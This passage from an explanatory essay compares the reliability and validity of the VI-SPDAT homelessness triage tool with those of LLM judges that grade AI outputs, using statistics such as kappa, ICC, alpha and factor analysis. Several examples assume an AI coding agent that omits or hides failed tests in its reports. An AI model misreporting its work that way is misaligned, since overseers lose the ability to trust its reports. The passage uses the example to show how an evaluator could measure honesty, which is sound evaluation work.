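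No single kappa threshold suits every purpose, but one sensible standard is how well people agree with each other on the same task. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, made this comparison on two datasets. On PandaLM, where the grader picks the better of two responses, the best LLM judge had a kappa of 0.753 with human labels, compared with 0.920 between people. On a set of 200 technical answers, the best judge had a kappa of 0.620, compared with 0.562 between people. The lower kappa on the technical answers is the better result relative to people, though it probably also means that the human labels on that set are noisy.

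### Why a high correlation is not enough

When graders give points instead of a pass or fail, evaluators often report the correlation between the graders' scores. A correlation measures whether two graders put responses in a similar order with similar spacing. It doesn't change if one grader scores every response 20 points lower.

Suppose Judge A gives five responses 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 points, and Judge B gives them 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, but with a pass mark of 60, Judge A passes four responses and Judge B passes two. The test publisher Pearson makes this point in its guidance on examiner agreement. Correlation suits two variables on different scales, such as height and weight, but examiners who use the same scale should be checked for agreement.

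The usual statistic for this is the intraclass correlation (ICC). To calculate it, a researcher first splits the variance of the scores, a measure of how much they differ, into parts with different causes. These parts are called variance components. In the version that measures absolute agreement, the ICC is the share that comes from real differences between responses:

ICC = response variance / (response variance + judge variance + leftover variance)

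In the example, the response variance is 250, the judge variance is 200, and the leftover variance is 0 because Judge B always scores exactly 20 points lower. The ICC is 250/450, or 0.56. Another version of the ICC leaves out the judge variance and would be 1 here. That version is suitable if one judge grades everything and only the ranking matters. Because the two versions can differ this much, a report that gives an ICC should state which one it used.

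Judge B's tendency to give lower scores is called severity. If the data include several judges, several prompts and repeated grading, the same method can estimate how much of the variance comes from each. A researcher can then work out whether adding judges, prompts or repetitions would improve the scores most.

### People who took the VI-SPDAT twice

The first peer-reviewed test of the VI-SPDAT's reliability came out about five years after the tool. Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability and Validity of the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool*, used service records of 1,495 people who had taken version 1 in a Midwestern county between 2014 and 2016. Their retest analysis covered smaller groups who had taken it twice. Salim's (2021) dissertation, *Examining the Reliability and Validity of the Second Version*, describes three of these groups, who were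 interviewed again within two weeks, one month and three months.

Homeless Hub's *New Research on the Reliability and Validity of the VI-SPDAT* (2018) reports that 89 percent of people interviewed twice got a different score the second time. Salim attributes the 89 percent to the four items that interviewers scored by observation, but the researchers describe it as a result for the tool's scores and discuss the observed items separately. Those items were also inconsistent, and version 2 dropped them.

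The 89 percent figure sounds worse than it is, because an exact match is a strict test on a scale with this many points. If scores have a standard deviation of 3 points and a reliability of 0.80, which many researchers would accept, random error alone would give about 79 percent of people a different score the second time. The size of the changes and the number of people who moved to a different housing band matter more, and the figure doesn't show either.

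Salim lists the explanations that Brown and colleagues considered for the unstable scores: some staff may have skewed scores to help their clients get housing, interviewers had little training, and clients may not have felt able to answer questions about addiction or illegal activity honestly. The study used records from ordinary practice, so it could not separate the effects of badly written questions from those of badly run interviews. The researchers argue that, for the same reason, their results likely reflect how the tool performs in real use. Both kinds of error affect any community that relies on the scores.

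A Utah study with a larger set of records covered people who took the VI-SPDAT, the longer SPDAT or the family version of either between August 2014 and October 2022. The National Low Income Housing Coalition's summary, *Research Identifies Limitations to Reliability of Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tools* (2025), puts the number of people at 28,825, but its counts for the four forms add up to only 14,835. Rehn's *Chronically Inaccurate?* (2026) reports 57,767 records for the whole Utah project and lists kappa and the ICC among its statistics.

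The long forms were more reliable than the short ones. The Utah researchers suggest that this is partly because staff must complete more training before using the long forms. Length probably helps too, because errors on separate questions partly cancel out over a longer form.

On all four forms, scores were also more consistent when the same person did both assessments. The researchers think familiarity leads to more open conversation and a better understanding of the client's needs. But an assessor who remembers giving a client 9 points may also be inclined to give 9 again, which would raise consistency without making either score more accurate. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need an independent record of the client's circumstances, such as medical files.

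Consistency fell as the time between assessments grew, with the sharpest drop between six months and a year. NLIHC gives the direction of these differences but no coefficients, so it is hard to compare the effect of changing assessors with that of a six-month gap. The direction fits the rest of the literature. Fackler and Cronley (2025) reviewed nine studies in *The Reliability and Validity of the VI-Spdat* and concluded that the tool lacked stability and reliability.

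### Telling error from real change

A person who scores 6 in January and 10 in July may have been measured badly, or may have lost a job and started drinking again. Park (2019), who analyzed 12,722 people's VI-SPDAT records from Washington, D.C., declined to calculate retest reliability because nobody could control for such changes in people's lives. Park couldn't measure agreement between interviewers either, because many records did not identify the interviewer.

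Comparing retests at different intervals can help separate random error from real change. Random error should be about the same size after two weeks as after a year, whereas real changes accumulate. Disagreement between interviews a few days apart is therefore mostly error, and any further disagreement that appears over the following months is mostly change. So the Utah drop after six months looks like real change, unless staff turnover or new training rules also affected the later assessments.

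With three interviews, a researcher can estimate both. Suppose scores correlate 0.60 between the first and second interviews, 0.60 between the second and third, and 0.48 between the first and third. If the tool is equally reliable each time, and if changes in the second period do not depend on changes in the first, then:

reliability = (0.60 × 0.60) / 0.48 = 0.75

Dividing 0.60 by 0.75 gives an estimated correlation of 0.80 between people's actual levels of vulnerability at one interview and the next. Measurement error lowers the observed correlation slightly more than real change in vulnerability does. The estimate would be too high if people remembered and repeated their earlier answers.

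AI developers can separate these two sources of variation without this algebra. If they grade the same saved responses twice, any difference in the scores comes from the grader. If they then grade new responses to the same prompts, any extra variation comes from the model, which may disclose a failed test on one run and omit it on the next. A developer would want to report the model's inconsistency because it is a fact about the model's honesty, whereas the grader's inconsistency only adds noise to the scores.

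In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) tested language models as triage workers, using saved questionnaire answers from 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people in St. Louis. A model compared two households at a time and chose which one should get the more intensive help, and an algorithm turned its choices into a full ranking. The researchers ran the whole procedure twice with each of two models, using the same answers both times.

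The two rankings from the same model still had little in common. For Llama 3 8B the correlations between runs ranged from 0.13 to 0.25, and for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 0.03 to 0.48. The researchers also found that different answers most influenced the ranking in each run. For families, living in a car had a small negative weight in one Llama ranking and a larger positive weight in the other.

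The researchers chose these small, old models because they could run them locally and keep the answers confidential. Using only a random 40 percent of the possible pairs may also have added noise. In a separate test of several larger models on ten public pairs of households, the models usually made the same choice each time they saw the same pair. The low correlations are therefore a poor guide to how consistent current models would be, but they show that a model can give a fluent, definite answer to every comparison and still produce a nearly arbitrary ranking.

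### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

The most thorough study of LLM judges as graders is Sunkavalli's *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), which tested 12 models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen on student essays. All 12 graded 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, using a rubric with five parts worth up to 200 points each. Eleven also graded 1,400 English essays from the public ASAP collection, in which two trained people had graded every essay. Each model graded each essay three times. Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses and methods before collecting the data, and the model calls cost about $460 in total.

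The 12 judges differed widely in severity. On the Brazilian essays, Llama 3.3 70B's scores averaged 30 points above the human reference and Claude Sonnet 4.6's averaged 189 points below it, a range of 219 points. Yet the judges' correlations with the human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, so an evaluator choosing a judge by correlation would have missed the differences in severity.

The Brazilian human scores came from online practice platforms, which published one set of scores per essay and nothing about the graders, so the zero point is uncertain, though the 219-point range does not depend on it. The English essays allow a better comparison with human graders. Their two trained graders differed in average severity by about 1 percent of the scale or less, while the judges' averages spanned 15 to 33 percent. Because 11 graders will usually span a wider range than two, Sunkavalli also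 compared standard deviations, and the judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the trained graders'.

The variance components for the Brazilian essays show where the differences came from.

| Source of differences in scores | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Essay topic | 836 | 3.5% |
| Essay, within a topic | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Judge's severity | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Judge's severity on particular topics | 245 | 1.0% |
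| Judge's opinion of particular essays | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Repeated grading by the same judge | 1,877 | 7.8% |

The top two rows make up 60 percent of the total. If they count as real differences between essays, one score from a randomly chosen judge has a reliability of about 0.60. Having that judge grade each essay three times would raise it only to 0.63, and more repetitions could not raise it above 0.65, because repetition shrinks only the last row. Using three different judges once each would raise it to 0.82. But the average judge scored 88 points below the human reference, so a large panel's score would be very stable but still too low.

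Sunkavalli found the same pattern for individual judges. With one or two gradings per essay, every judge was highly consistent with itself. Turning the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, down to zero removed between 38 and 100 percent of the remaining inconsistency. But on three of the four sets of English essays, the judges were still less accurate than a trained person, as even the best judge's scores were further from one trained grader's scores than the other trained grader's were. On one six-grade set, for example, the best judge's typical error was 0.85 grades and the second person's was 0.63.

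A judge's severity can also depend on the quality of the work. On the Brazilian essays, judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points too high on average and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Part of this pattern comes from ranking the essays by their human scores. The top fifth includes some essays that the human grader overrated, and almost any other grader will score those lower. Sunkavalli checked for this on the English essays by using one person's grades to sort them and comparing the judges' scores with the other person's. Judges still scored weak essays too high and strong ones too low on two sets, but the pattern was absent on one set and reversed on another. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge is equally strict with good and bad responses.

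A judge's severity also doesn't carry over reliably to another rubric. When Sunkavalli reworded the rubrics, about 94 percent of pairs of judges stayed in the same order of severity in Portuguese, but only about 78 percent did in English. Asking for one overall score instead of five part-scores moved some judges by most of a standard deviation.

These results all come from essay grading, and the judges were limited to 100 tokens (word fragments) per answer, which left no room to reason before grading. Judges that can reason first might do better. A judge's severity matters when someone compares a score with a fixed standard or with a score from a different judge. If the same judge grades two models, a constant offset doesn't change the difference between their scores. Sunkavalli found no solid evidence that correcting for severity changed which judges agreed best with people.

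### When a new version replaces the judge

Developers regularly replace judge models with new versions, and an evaluator who uses one through an online service may have to switch. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same Brazilian essays.

| Change of judge | Change in average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
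| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance could explain. Some were increases and others decreases, even within the Sonnet family. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two school years, its students' average would have fallen by 133 points even if their writing was no worse. Because all the judges ran on one company's servers, the shifts may partly reflect changes in how that company ran the models.

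Sunkavalli predicted that a new version would change severity but leave agreement with people about the same, but agreement clearly changed in four of the five pairs. Falling agreement can therefore be a warning that the judge has changed, though it doesn't show whether scores went up or down. The provider also cut off access to Claude Sonnet 4 during the study, so that judge never graded the English essays.

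Yang and colleagues studied the same problem with judges that mostly choose the better of two responses. They tested four sizes of the Qwen3 model and four successive MiniMax releases on four datasets. Of 18 comparisons between one version and the next, only two showed a statistically reliable gain in accuracy, both from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size up. No MiniMax release was reliably better than the one before it, and no judge was best on every dataset.

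This looks milder than Sunkavalli's result, but the tasks differ. A judge that only chooses between two responses gives no scores, so its choices can't show a change in severity. Equally accurate judges can also reach different verdicts, since two judges can each be right 80 percent of the time and make different mistakes. An evaluator who gives points should expect larger shifts than Yang and colleagues found.

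When a judge chooses between two responses, its verdict can depend on which one it sees first. When the researchers swapped the order, the smallest Qwen3 model changed its verdict 32 percent of the time, and MiniMax M2.7, a much more accurate judge, still did so 14.7 percent of the time. An evaluator can deal with this by showing every pair in both orders. The surrounding software can also affect the results. In one experiment, two judges debated each pair, and if the program could not read a judge's first verdict, it recorded a vote for response A. The researchers had not logged how often this happened, so they could not say how much of the large improvement from debate was real.

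### Juries and anchor sets

A common response to unreliable judges is to use more votes. This works if the voters make different mistakes. If the errors of K voters have a correlation of ρ with each other, then averaging their votes is worth about as much as averaging this many independent ones:

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

Yang and colleagues found that when one Qwen3 judge voted several times on the same pair, its errors had a correlation of at least 0.94. At 0.95, five votes are equivalent to 1.04 independent votes. For MiniMax judges the correlation was about 0.7, which makes five votes equivalent to 1.3. In practice, five votes raised the smallest Qwen3's accuracy only from 46.3 to 48.2 percent on a deliberately difficult test. Juries of different models also did worse than independent voters would have, probably because the models find the same cases hard.

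Sunkavalli tested a different remedy, correcting the judge with human grades. People grade a small set of essays, called anchors, and the evaluator measures how far the judge's scores are from theirs on average. If the judge is 150 points too low, the evaluator adds 150 points to all its scores. Without correction, the judges' typical error on new essays was 191 points. Ten anchors reduced it to 167 points, 30 to 162 and 100 to 160. Letting the correction vary with the score reduced the error to 154. A more flexible method that matched the whole distribution of scores did worse, at 178, because it fitted noise in the small anchor set.

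Most of the benefit came from the first 10 anchors, and most of the error remained. The correction removes a judge's severity, but it can't fix a judge that ranks essays in the wrong order. Some of the remaining error must also come from errors in the human scores.

Anchors work better when a new version replaces the judge. Correcting each Sonnet version with its own 100 anchors reduced the false 133-point decline to almost nothing on average, and the remaining error was within 13 points in 95 percent of simulated cases. An evaluator can detect such a change by grading a fixed set of essays with both versions and comparing the scores. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86 percent of the time, but the fifth, the 19-point Opus shift, required about 100.

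An AI developer can do the same with saved transcripts by grading a few dozen old ones with both the old and new judge before switching, and keeping each judge's scores separate until the correction is in place. This comparison requires scores from the old judge, which may become unavailable, so the developer would save them before there is any plan to switch. Sunkavalli also found that asking about each part of the rubric in a separate call roughly halved halo, the tendency of a general impression to influence separate scores.

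### What error does at a cut-off

Reliability has no units, which makes it hard to relate to a decision. The standard error of measurement converts it into points. It is the typical distance between a person's score and the average that the person would get over many equivalent interviews:

standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

Suppose VI-SPDAT scores in a city have a standard deviation of 3 points and a reliability of 0.60. The standard error is then 3 × √0.40, or 1.9 points, and a 95 percent interval extends about 3.7 points on either side of a score. The middle band of the VI-SPDAT covers only four scores, from 4 to 7. For a man who scores 6, the plausible range runs from about 2 to 10, and scores in that range can lead to a recommendation of no housing help, a short rent subsidy or a permanent apartment with support.

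Narrowing the 95 percent band to one point on either side would require a reliability of 0.97. Few short questionnaires come close to that, so it is usually better to stop treating a one-point difference as meaningful. For example, a community could give the longer assessment to everyone within a few points of a cut-off.

Frequent reassessment makes the problem worse if a community acts on each person's highest score. The Utah researchers recommend reassessing often because people's lives change, and some places require it. The State of Indiana's *How to Guide for Updating VI-SPDAT Assessments Older than 90 Days* (2022) calls for a new VI-SPDAT once a client has been in the system for 90 days. But a person whose long-run average is 7 has about a 40 percent chance of scoring 8 or more in any one interview, given the same standard error. Over three interviews with independent errors, the chance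 of reaching 8 at least once is 78 percent. People who get more interviews would therefore have an advantage unrelated to need. Averaging the recent scores would reduce the error but would delay the response to a real crisis.

An LLM judge's severity can cause more wrong pass/fail decisions than its random error. Sunkavalli set a pass mark of 600 on the Brazilian essays and used Nova Lite, a judge that was 148 points too severe. Of all the essays, 56 percent passed by the human score but failed by the judge's. Correcting the judge with 100 anchors reduced these false failures to 10 percent, but it raised false passes from 1 to 16 percent because adding points to every essay made some weak ones pass. The corrected judge still got 26 percent of the decisions wrong. On one set of English essays, the uncorrected judges wrongly failed between 11 and 86 percent, compared with 4 percent for a second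 trained person.

Pass marks for AI behavior usually apply to an average over many responses, so random error matters less than it does for a homeless person with one interview. Severity doesn't average out. Take the developer who sends a model back for training if it endorses users' mistakes more than 25 percent of the time, and suppose the true rate is 22 percent. A lenient judge catches 95 percent of the endorsements and wrongly marks 2 percent of the other responses. A strict judge catches 98 percent and wrongly marks 8 percent. Their expected scores are:

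lenient judge: 0.22 × 0.95 + 0.78 × 0.02 = 0.225

strict judge: 0.22 × 0.98 + 0.78 × 0.08 = 0.278

The model passes with one judge and fails with the other. With 500 prompts, the 95 percent margin of sampling error is about 4 points either way. With 50,000 prompts, it shrinks to less than half a point, but the two judges' scores remain 5 points apart.

If the developer knows a judge's error rates, the correction is simple:

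true rate = (score − false marks) / (share caught − false marks)

For the strict judge this is (0.278 − 0.08) / (0.98 − 0.08) = 0.22, and the lenient judge's score gives the same answer. To estimate the error rates, people have to grade a large enough sample of the same model's responses. If the 8 percent came from only 100 acceptable responses, the uncertainty in that figure would move the corrected rate by almost 5 points either way, more than the distance between this model and the cut-off. With 1,000 acceptable responses, it would move the rate by about 1.5 points.

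Some systems apply the cut-off to each response separately, for example to block unsafe answers or choose training examples. Each decision then depends on a single score, as with the VI-SPDAT, so the judge's errors on individual responses matter as much as its severity. A developer can estimate the effect of these errors by having two different judges grade the same few hundred saved responses and counting how many decisions change.

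## Test whether the criteria add up to one scale

Two people can each score 8 on the VI-SPDAT without sharing a single point. One may be an older man who sleeps outside and often ends up in jail or the emergency room. The other may be a younger woman in a shelter with depression, an addiction and a chronic illness. A community that ranks people by their totals treats them as equally vulnerable. Even if every interviewer would give them the same scores, ranking them equally makes sense only if all the points measure one thing, or if somebody has good reasons for adding up different things.

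### Scales and indices

Psychometricians call a set of items a scale if one property causes the answers to all of them. Depression causes poor sleep, hopelessness and loss of appetite, so the answers to questions about these symptoms tend to rise and fall together. Dropping one question makes the total noisier but hardly changes what it measures.

The items in an index together make up the property it measures. For example, a count of stressful events in the past year might include divorces, burglaries and layoffs. People who get divorced are not especially likely to be burgled, but that doesn't make the count worse. Dropping layoffs, however, would change what the count measures.

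A rubric for a single task is usually an index. The coding agent's closing message should list the changed files and admit the failed tests, but an agent can do one without the other. A claim that one model is more honest than another is closer to a scale, because it implies that models that are more candid about tests also tend to be more candid about sources.

### Cronbach's alpha

The usual statistic for whether items go together is Cronbach's alpha. For k items:

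α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total)

If the items are unrelated, the two variances are equal and alpha is 0. If the items all vary by the same amount, the formula becomes:

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the average correlation between two items. Researchers often treat 0.70 as the minimum.

Alpha rises with the number of items, even if they have little in common. In the Washington, D.C., records, Park found an alpha of 0.832 for the VI-SPDAT's 34 questions. By the second formula, an alpha that high requires an average correlation between questions of only about 0.13. Five questions with the same average correlation would have an alpha of 0.42.

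A high alpha doesn't prove that the criteria measure a single property, either. Suppose a rubric has five criteria about honesty and five about formatting. Criteria in the same group correlate at 0.5, and criteria in different groups don't correlate at all. The average correlation over all pairs is 0.22, and alpha is 0.74. A developer who looked only at alpha would conclude that all ten criteria measured the same property.

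For a scale, alpha estimates how closely the total would match the total from another set of similar items. Alpha is a poor test of an index, because each item is included for its own content and the set cannot be swapped for a similar one.

### Factor analysis of the VI-SPDAT

Factor analysis uses the whole pattern of correlations between answers. To test whether one property lies behind all the answers, a researcher estimates a loading for each question, which is its correlation with that property. The predicted correlation between any two questions is the product of their loadings. If a question about being attacked has a loading of 0.6 and one about debts has a loading of 0.3, their answers should have a correlation of 0.18. Confirmatory factor analysis finds the loadings that fit best and measures how far the predicted correlations are from the observed ones.

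The comparative fit index (CFI) is the share of misfit that the model removes, compared with a model in which no questions are related. Researchers usually want at least 0.90. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the misfit that remains, so lower is better. Park required an RMSEA below 0.05, while Salim accepted up to 0.08 in a dissertation on 204 chronically homeless adults in Charlotte, North Carolina.

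| | Park | Salim |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12,722 | 204 |
| Alpha, all 34 questions | 0.832 | 0.795 |
| One factor: CFI | 0.678 | 0.807 |
| One factor: RMSEA | 0.058 | 0.074 |
| General factor plus domains: CFI | 0.851 | 0.835 |
| General factor plus domains: RMSEA | 0.041 | 0.069 |

A one-factor model fits poorly in both cities by the CFI, and so do the models that add factors for the domains. The RMSEA figures look better, but Park's numbers imply that even a model with no relations between questions would have an RMSEA of only about 0.10, because the questions have so little in common. In Salim's second model, the estimated correlation with overall vulnerability was above 1 for three of the four domain factors, which is impossible and usually means that the model is wrong or the sample is too small.

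These problems did not show up in alpha. In Washington, the CFI of the one-factor model fell from 0.701 for the 2016 records to 0.606 for those from early 2019, while alpha stayed between 0.82 and 0.84.

In Park's data, ten of the 34 questions correlated less than 0.30 with the total. The weakest were those on income (0.00), pregnancy (0.05), HIV or AIDS (0.07) and repeated homelessness (0.12). Brown and colleagues had already found similar problems in version 1. Homeless Hub reports that some questions had little to do with vulnerability and others were related to it in the wrong direction, so that having a health condition went with lower vulnerability. The questions on daily functioning and physical health did worst. Because "vulnerability" here means whatever the questions have in common, the reversed result means that people with the condition reported fewer of the other problems, not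 that they were safer.

The separate domains also had low alphas. In Charlotte they were 0.73 for risks, 0.65 for wellness, 0.28 for socialization and daily functions, and −0.23 for the history of homelessness. Salim quotes similar figures from Travis County, Texas, where the history domain had an alpha of 0.06 and the whole tool 0.82. In Utah, according to NLIHC, even the overall consistency of the short forms was poor, while that of the long forms was good. The other totals may be higher because Park and Salim analyzed the 34 separate questions, and alpha would be lower for the 17 scored points.

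### The best case for the VI-SPDAT

A defender can reply that the VI-SPDAT is an index, so low alphas don't count against it. The history domain is the best example. In Charlotte, people earned the same point either by being homeless for at least a year or by having at least four episodes of homelessness in three years. Someone continuously homeless for three years has had only one episode, which is why answers to the two questions were negatively correlated (−0.30). The scoring rule is sensible because it covers two kinds of long-term homelessness, and dropping one question to improve alpha would make the tool worse.

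HIV and pregnancy are also good reasons to house someone quickly, whether or not they go together with debts or arrests. Few people report either one, and a yes-or-no question that nearly everyone answers the same way can't correlate strongly with a total score. When Salim removed 11 weak questions and regrouped the rest, a five-factor model reached a CFI of 0.941. But the 11 included HIV, pregnancy and all three questions on the history of homelessness, so the better-fitting tool would no longer cover how long a person had been homeless. The CFI is probably also inflated, since Salim chose the questions and tested the model on the same 204 people.

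This defense is right about the low alphas, but it also means that the overall alphas of about 0.8 aren't evidence for the tool. The choice of items and weights also matters more in an index than in a scale, where points are roughly interchangeable because they all reflect one property. Someone has to justify giving one point each for being over 60 and for having debts. The USC Center for AI in Society offered a justification for its revised tool by basing the points on later adverse events.

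Different lists also measure different kinds of vulnerability. The *Scoping review of the characteristics assessed by vulnerability indices applied to people experiencing homelessness* covers both the original Vulnerability Index and an index of HIV vulnerability from a study in Colombia. A person could rank high on one and low on the other without either result being wrong.

The defense also doesn't explain why the VI-SPDAT correlates so weakly with some of the things it asks about. About 65 people in Charlotte filled in standard health questionnaires within four weeks of their VI-SPDAT interview. Their total scores correlated 0.42 with symptoms of post-traumatic stress and 0.34 with psychiatric symptoms, but only 0.05 with self-rated physical health. No domain score was clearly related to physical health either, even though the wellness domain asks about chronic illness and disability.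 With so few people, the true correlation between total score and physical health could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.3, but an index with several questions on physical health should correlate with it more strongly than that.

A successor tool has a clearer structure but some of the same trouble. Fackler, Cronley and King (2026), in *An Examination of the Measurement Invariance and Construct Validity of the Housing Prioritization Tool*, analyzed records of 1,180 homeless adults in a Midwestern county. They found five factors, which together explained 57 percent of the variance:

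- mental health and frequent use of services
- long-term homelessness
- physical health
- violence from other people
- criminal activity, income and emergency room visits

A second analysis confirmed the five factors, with a fit the researchers call adequate. The factors were distinct, but the tool failed the test of convergent validity, which usually means that items on the same factor had too little in common. It is hard to name a property that criminal activity, income and emergency room visits would all reflect. If the five factors are real, a community could use five separate scores and decide openly how much each should count.

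### Five criteria on Arena-Hard Auto

AI rubrics often have the opposite problem, in which criteria that should be distinct get nearly the same scores. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions in which an LLM judge compares each model's answer with a fixed baseline model's answer. Four judges (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B) compared the answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, using a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Each judge then considered how much each criterion should matter for the task and gave an overall verdict on the same scale.

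The rank correlations between criteria were often above 0.93. The researchers also used a discriminant check called the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, which compares correlations between criteria with correlations within them:

ratio = average correlation between criteria / √(average within the first × average within the second)

Suppose a judge's correctness scores on different questions correlate 0.40 with each other on average, and its style scores also correlate 0.40 with each other. If correctness on one question correlates 0.36 with style on another, the ratio is 0.36/0.40, or 0.90. Researchers usually conclude that two criteria are not distinct when this ratio is above 0.85. Several pairs of criteria on Arena-Hard Auto had ratios near or above 0.85.

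Correctness, completeness and style still had seemingly excellent alphas of about 0.90 or more, with the 500 questions as the items. But with 500 items, an average correlation of 0.02 between items is enough for an alpha of 0.91.

Feuer and colleagues then tested whether a judge's overall verdicts followed from its scores on the five criteria. They predicted each verdict from those scores, first with one fixed weight per criterion and then with a model that also allowed curved relationships and interactions between criteria. The table shows how much of the variance in the verdicts the better model left unexplained.

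| Judge | Unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

At face value, the gap means that the DeepSeek judge filled in the rubric and then decided on some other basis, but part of the gap has other causes. The instructions told judges to reweight the criteria for each task. A judge that gave most weight to correctness for code and to style for poems would be following them, yet no fixed set of weights could reproduce its verdicts. DeepSeek also failed to give readable scores in 8 to 40 percent of cases, depending on the setup, and the program counted a missing score as a tie. GPT-4o-mini almost always gave readable scores, so its 26 percent is probably the most trustworthy figure.

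All four judges date from 2024 or early 2025 and are far weaker than current models, so the percentages are poor estimates for a judge a developer would choose now. The test is easy to repeat on any judge that gives both criterion scores and an overall verdict, and it needs no human grades.

### How the ratings hid the problem

Readers of an Arena-Hard Auto ranking see none of this detail. The benchmark converts the verdicts into wins and losses against the baseline, counting a strong preference three times as much as a weak one. It then fits the Bradley-Terry model, which developers also use for reward models, to give each AI model a single rating, like a chess player's Elo rating. When Feuer and colleagues repeated their analysis on these ratings, the five criteria explained 99.8 percent of the variance.

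The researchers blame the rating method, which forces every model onto a single scale, but simple averaging probably accounts for much of the improvement. If a judge prefers a model's answers 55 percent of the time, the judge's choice on any one question is nearly random, but the average over 500 questions is fairly stable. Each comparison also included only about a dozen models, and with so few ratings, five criteria can explain a good deal of the variation by chance.

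Averaging removes random inconsistency, so a smooth ranking can be correct even when single verdicts are erratic. But it doesn't remove a consistent preference for something outside the rubric, such as length. Arena-Hard Auto also compares each model only with the baseline, so it has no direct matches between the other models that could contradict the ranking. To find out whether the judge applied the rubric, an evaluator has to check the separate criterion scores and verdicts.

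### Halo, or models that are good at everything

High correlations between criteria can come from halo, where a judge's general impression of an answer affects its score on every criterion. But the correlations can also be accurate, because better models tend to write answers that are both more correct and more complete. The models in Feuer and colleagues' first comparison ranged from OPT-125m, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. A model that can barely form a sentence will lose on all five criteria with any competent judge. Comparing models of similar ability, or many answers from one model, would remove much of the correlation that comes from real differences in ability.

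Another way to tell halo from real overlap is to score each criterion in its own call, which roughly halved halo in Sunkavalli's essay audit. The essays were the same in both conditions, so the reduction must come from how the judge graded them. What remained could be real overlap, or an impression that the judge forms again each time it reads the essay. Feuer and colleagues also tried separate scoring and found that the scores changed a great deal while the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. They take this as evidence that scoring everything at once did not cause the problems they found. But a ranking can stay the same even if halo shrinks, so comparing the correlations between criteria would be a better test.

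An evaluator with two judges can use a design that Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959. Suppose one judge's correctness and style scores correlate 0.90, but its correctness scores correlate only 0.50 with the other judge's style scores. Suppose also that the two judges' scores for the same criterion correlate 0.80. Disagreement between the judges lowers the 0.50, and dividing by 0.80 corrects for this, giving about 0.63. The difference between 0.63 and 0.90 is probably halo. If the same fluent prose impresses both judges, however, even 0.63 is too high an estimate of the correlation between correctness and style.

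Editing the answers avoids that problem. For the coding agent, a developer could write four versions of one closing message, varying whether it includes the admission that two tests failed and whether the prose is polished or clumsy. If polishing the prose raises the honesty score by 0.2 while the facts stay the same, that increase is a halo effect.

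## Test whether the score changes when the behavior changes

A developer can check for a halo effect by polishing an agent's prose without changing the facts and seeing whether its honesty score rises. The developer can also remove a statement from the agent's message, such as an admission that two tests failed, and leave the rest unchanged. If the score measures honesty, it should fall.

Another test is whether the score agrees with other good measures of the same construct, which psychologists call convergent evidence. Housing researchers have had to rely on this test because they can't change a person's circumstances and repeat the interview. AI developers can use it too, and they can also change the behavior and check whether the score changes.

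### The VI-SPDAT and clinical scales

The weak correlations that Wilkey and colleagues cite come from M. Lori Thomas's evaluation of a campaign to house chronically homeless people in Charlotte, North Carolina. According to UNC Charlotte's *Housing First Charlotte-Mecklenburg Research & Evaluation Project Process Evaluation Final Report* (2020), the campaign offered apartments to people on a registry, ranked by vulnerability and how long they had been homeless. In 2019 Thomas's team compared the VI-SPDAT scores of 197 participants with their answers to established questionnaires.

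| Questionnaire | Correlation with VI-SPDAT score |
|---|---|
| Psychiatric symptoms | 0.227 |
| Symptoms of post-traumatic stress | 0.225 |
| Alcohol problems | 0.158 |
| Drug problems | 0.132 |
| Mental health (higher is better) | −0.175 |
| Physical health (higher is better) | −0.056 |

Every correlation has the expected sign, but even the strongest accounts for only about 5 percent of the variance. Measurement error can't explain much of why the correlations are so weak. Dividing a correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities estimates what it would be without measurement error. If the reliability were only 0.60 for the VI-SPDAT and 0.80 for the symptom scale, this correction would raise the correlation from 0.227 to 0.33.

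The time between questionnaires may matter more. In Salim's sample from the same project, an average of 11 weeks, and as many as 64, separated the VI-SPDAT from the other questionnaires. Salim's stronger correlations with post-traumatic stress and psychiatric symptoms come only from the people who completed both within four weeks. That group was small, so part of the difference could be chance. Salim also used only version 2 of the tool, while Thomas's sample probably included both versions, because Charlotte switched during the study. The correlation with physical health stayed near zero in both analyses.

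The results count against using the VI-SPDAT to find the people with the worst health, especially in Charlotte, where it was the main tool for setting priorities rather than a prescreen. They don't prove that it fails to measure vulnerability in a broader sense, because a total that also counts debts, arrests and nights outdoors shouldn't match any one health scale closely. Thomas's team interviewed 115 community leaders, managers and front-line workers in Charlotte, whose concerns included how the tool scored mental illness. From May 2017, caseworkers there could ask a three-person committee to review anyone whose score seemed to understate their vulnerability.

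### When judges and people agree

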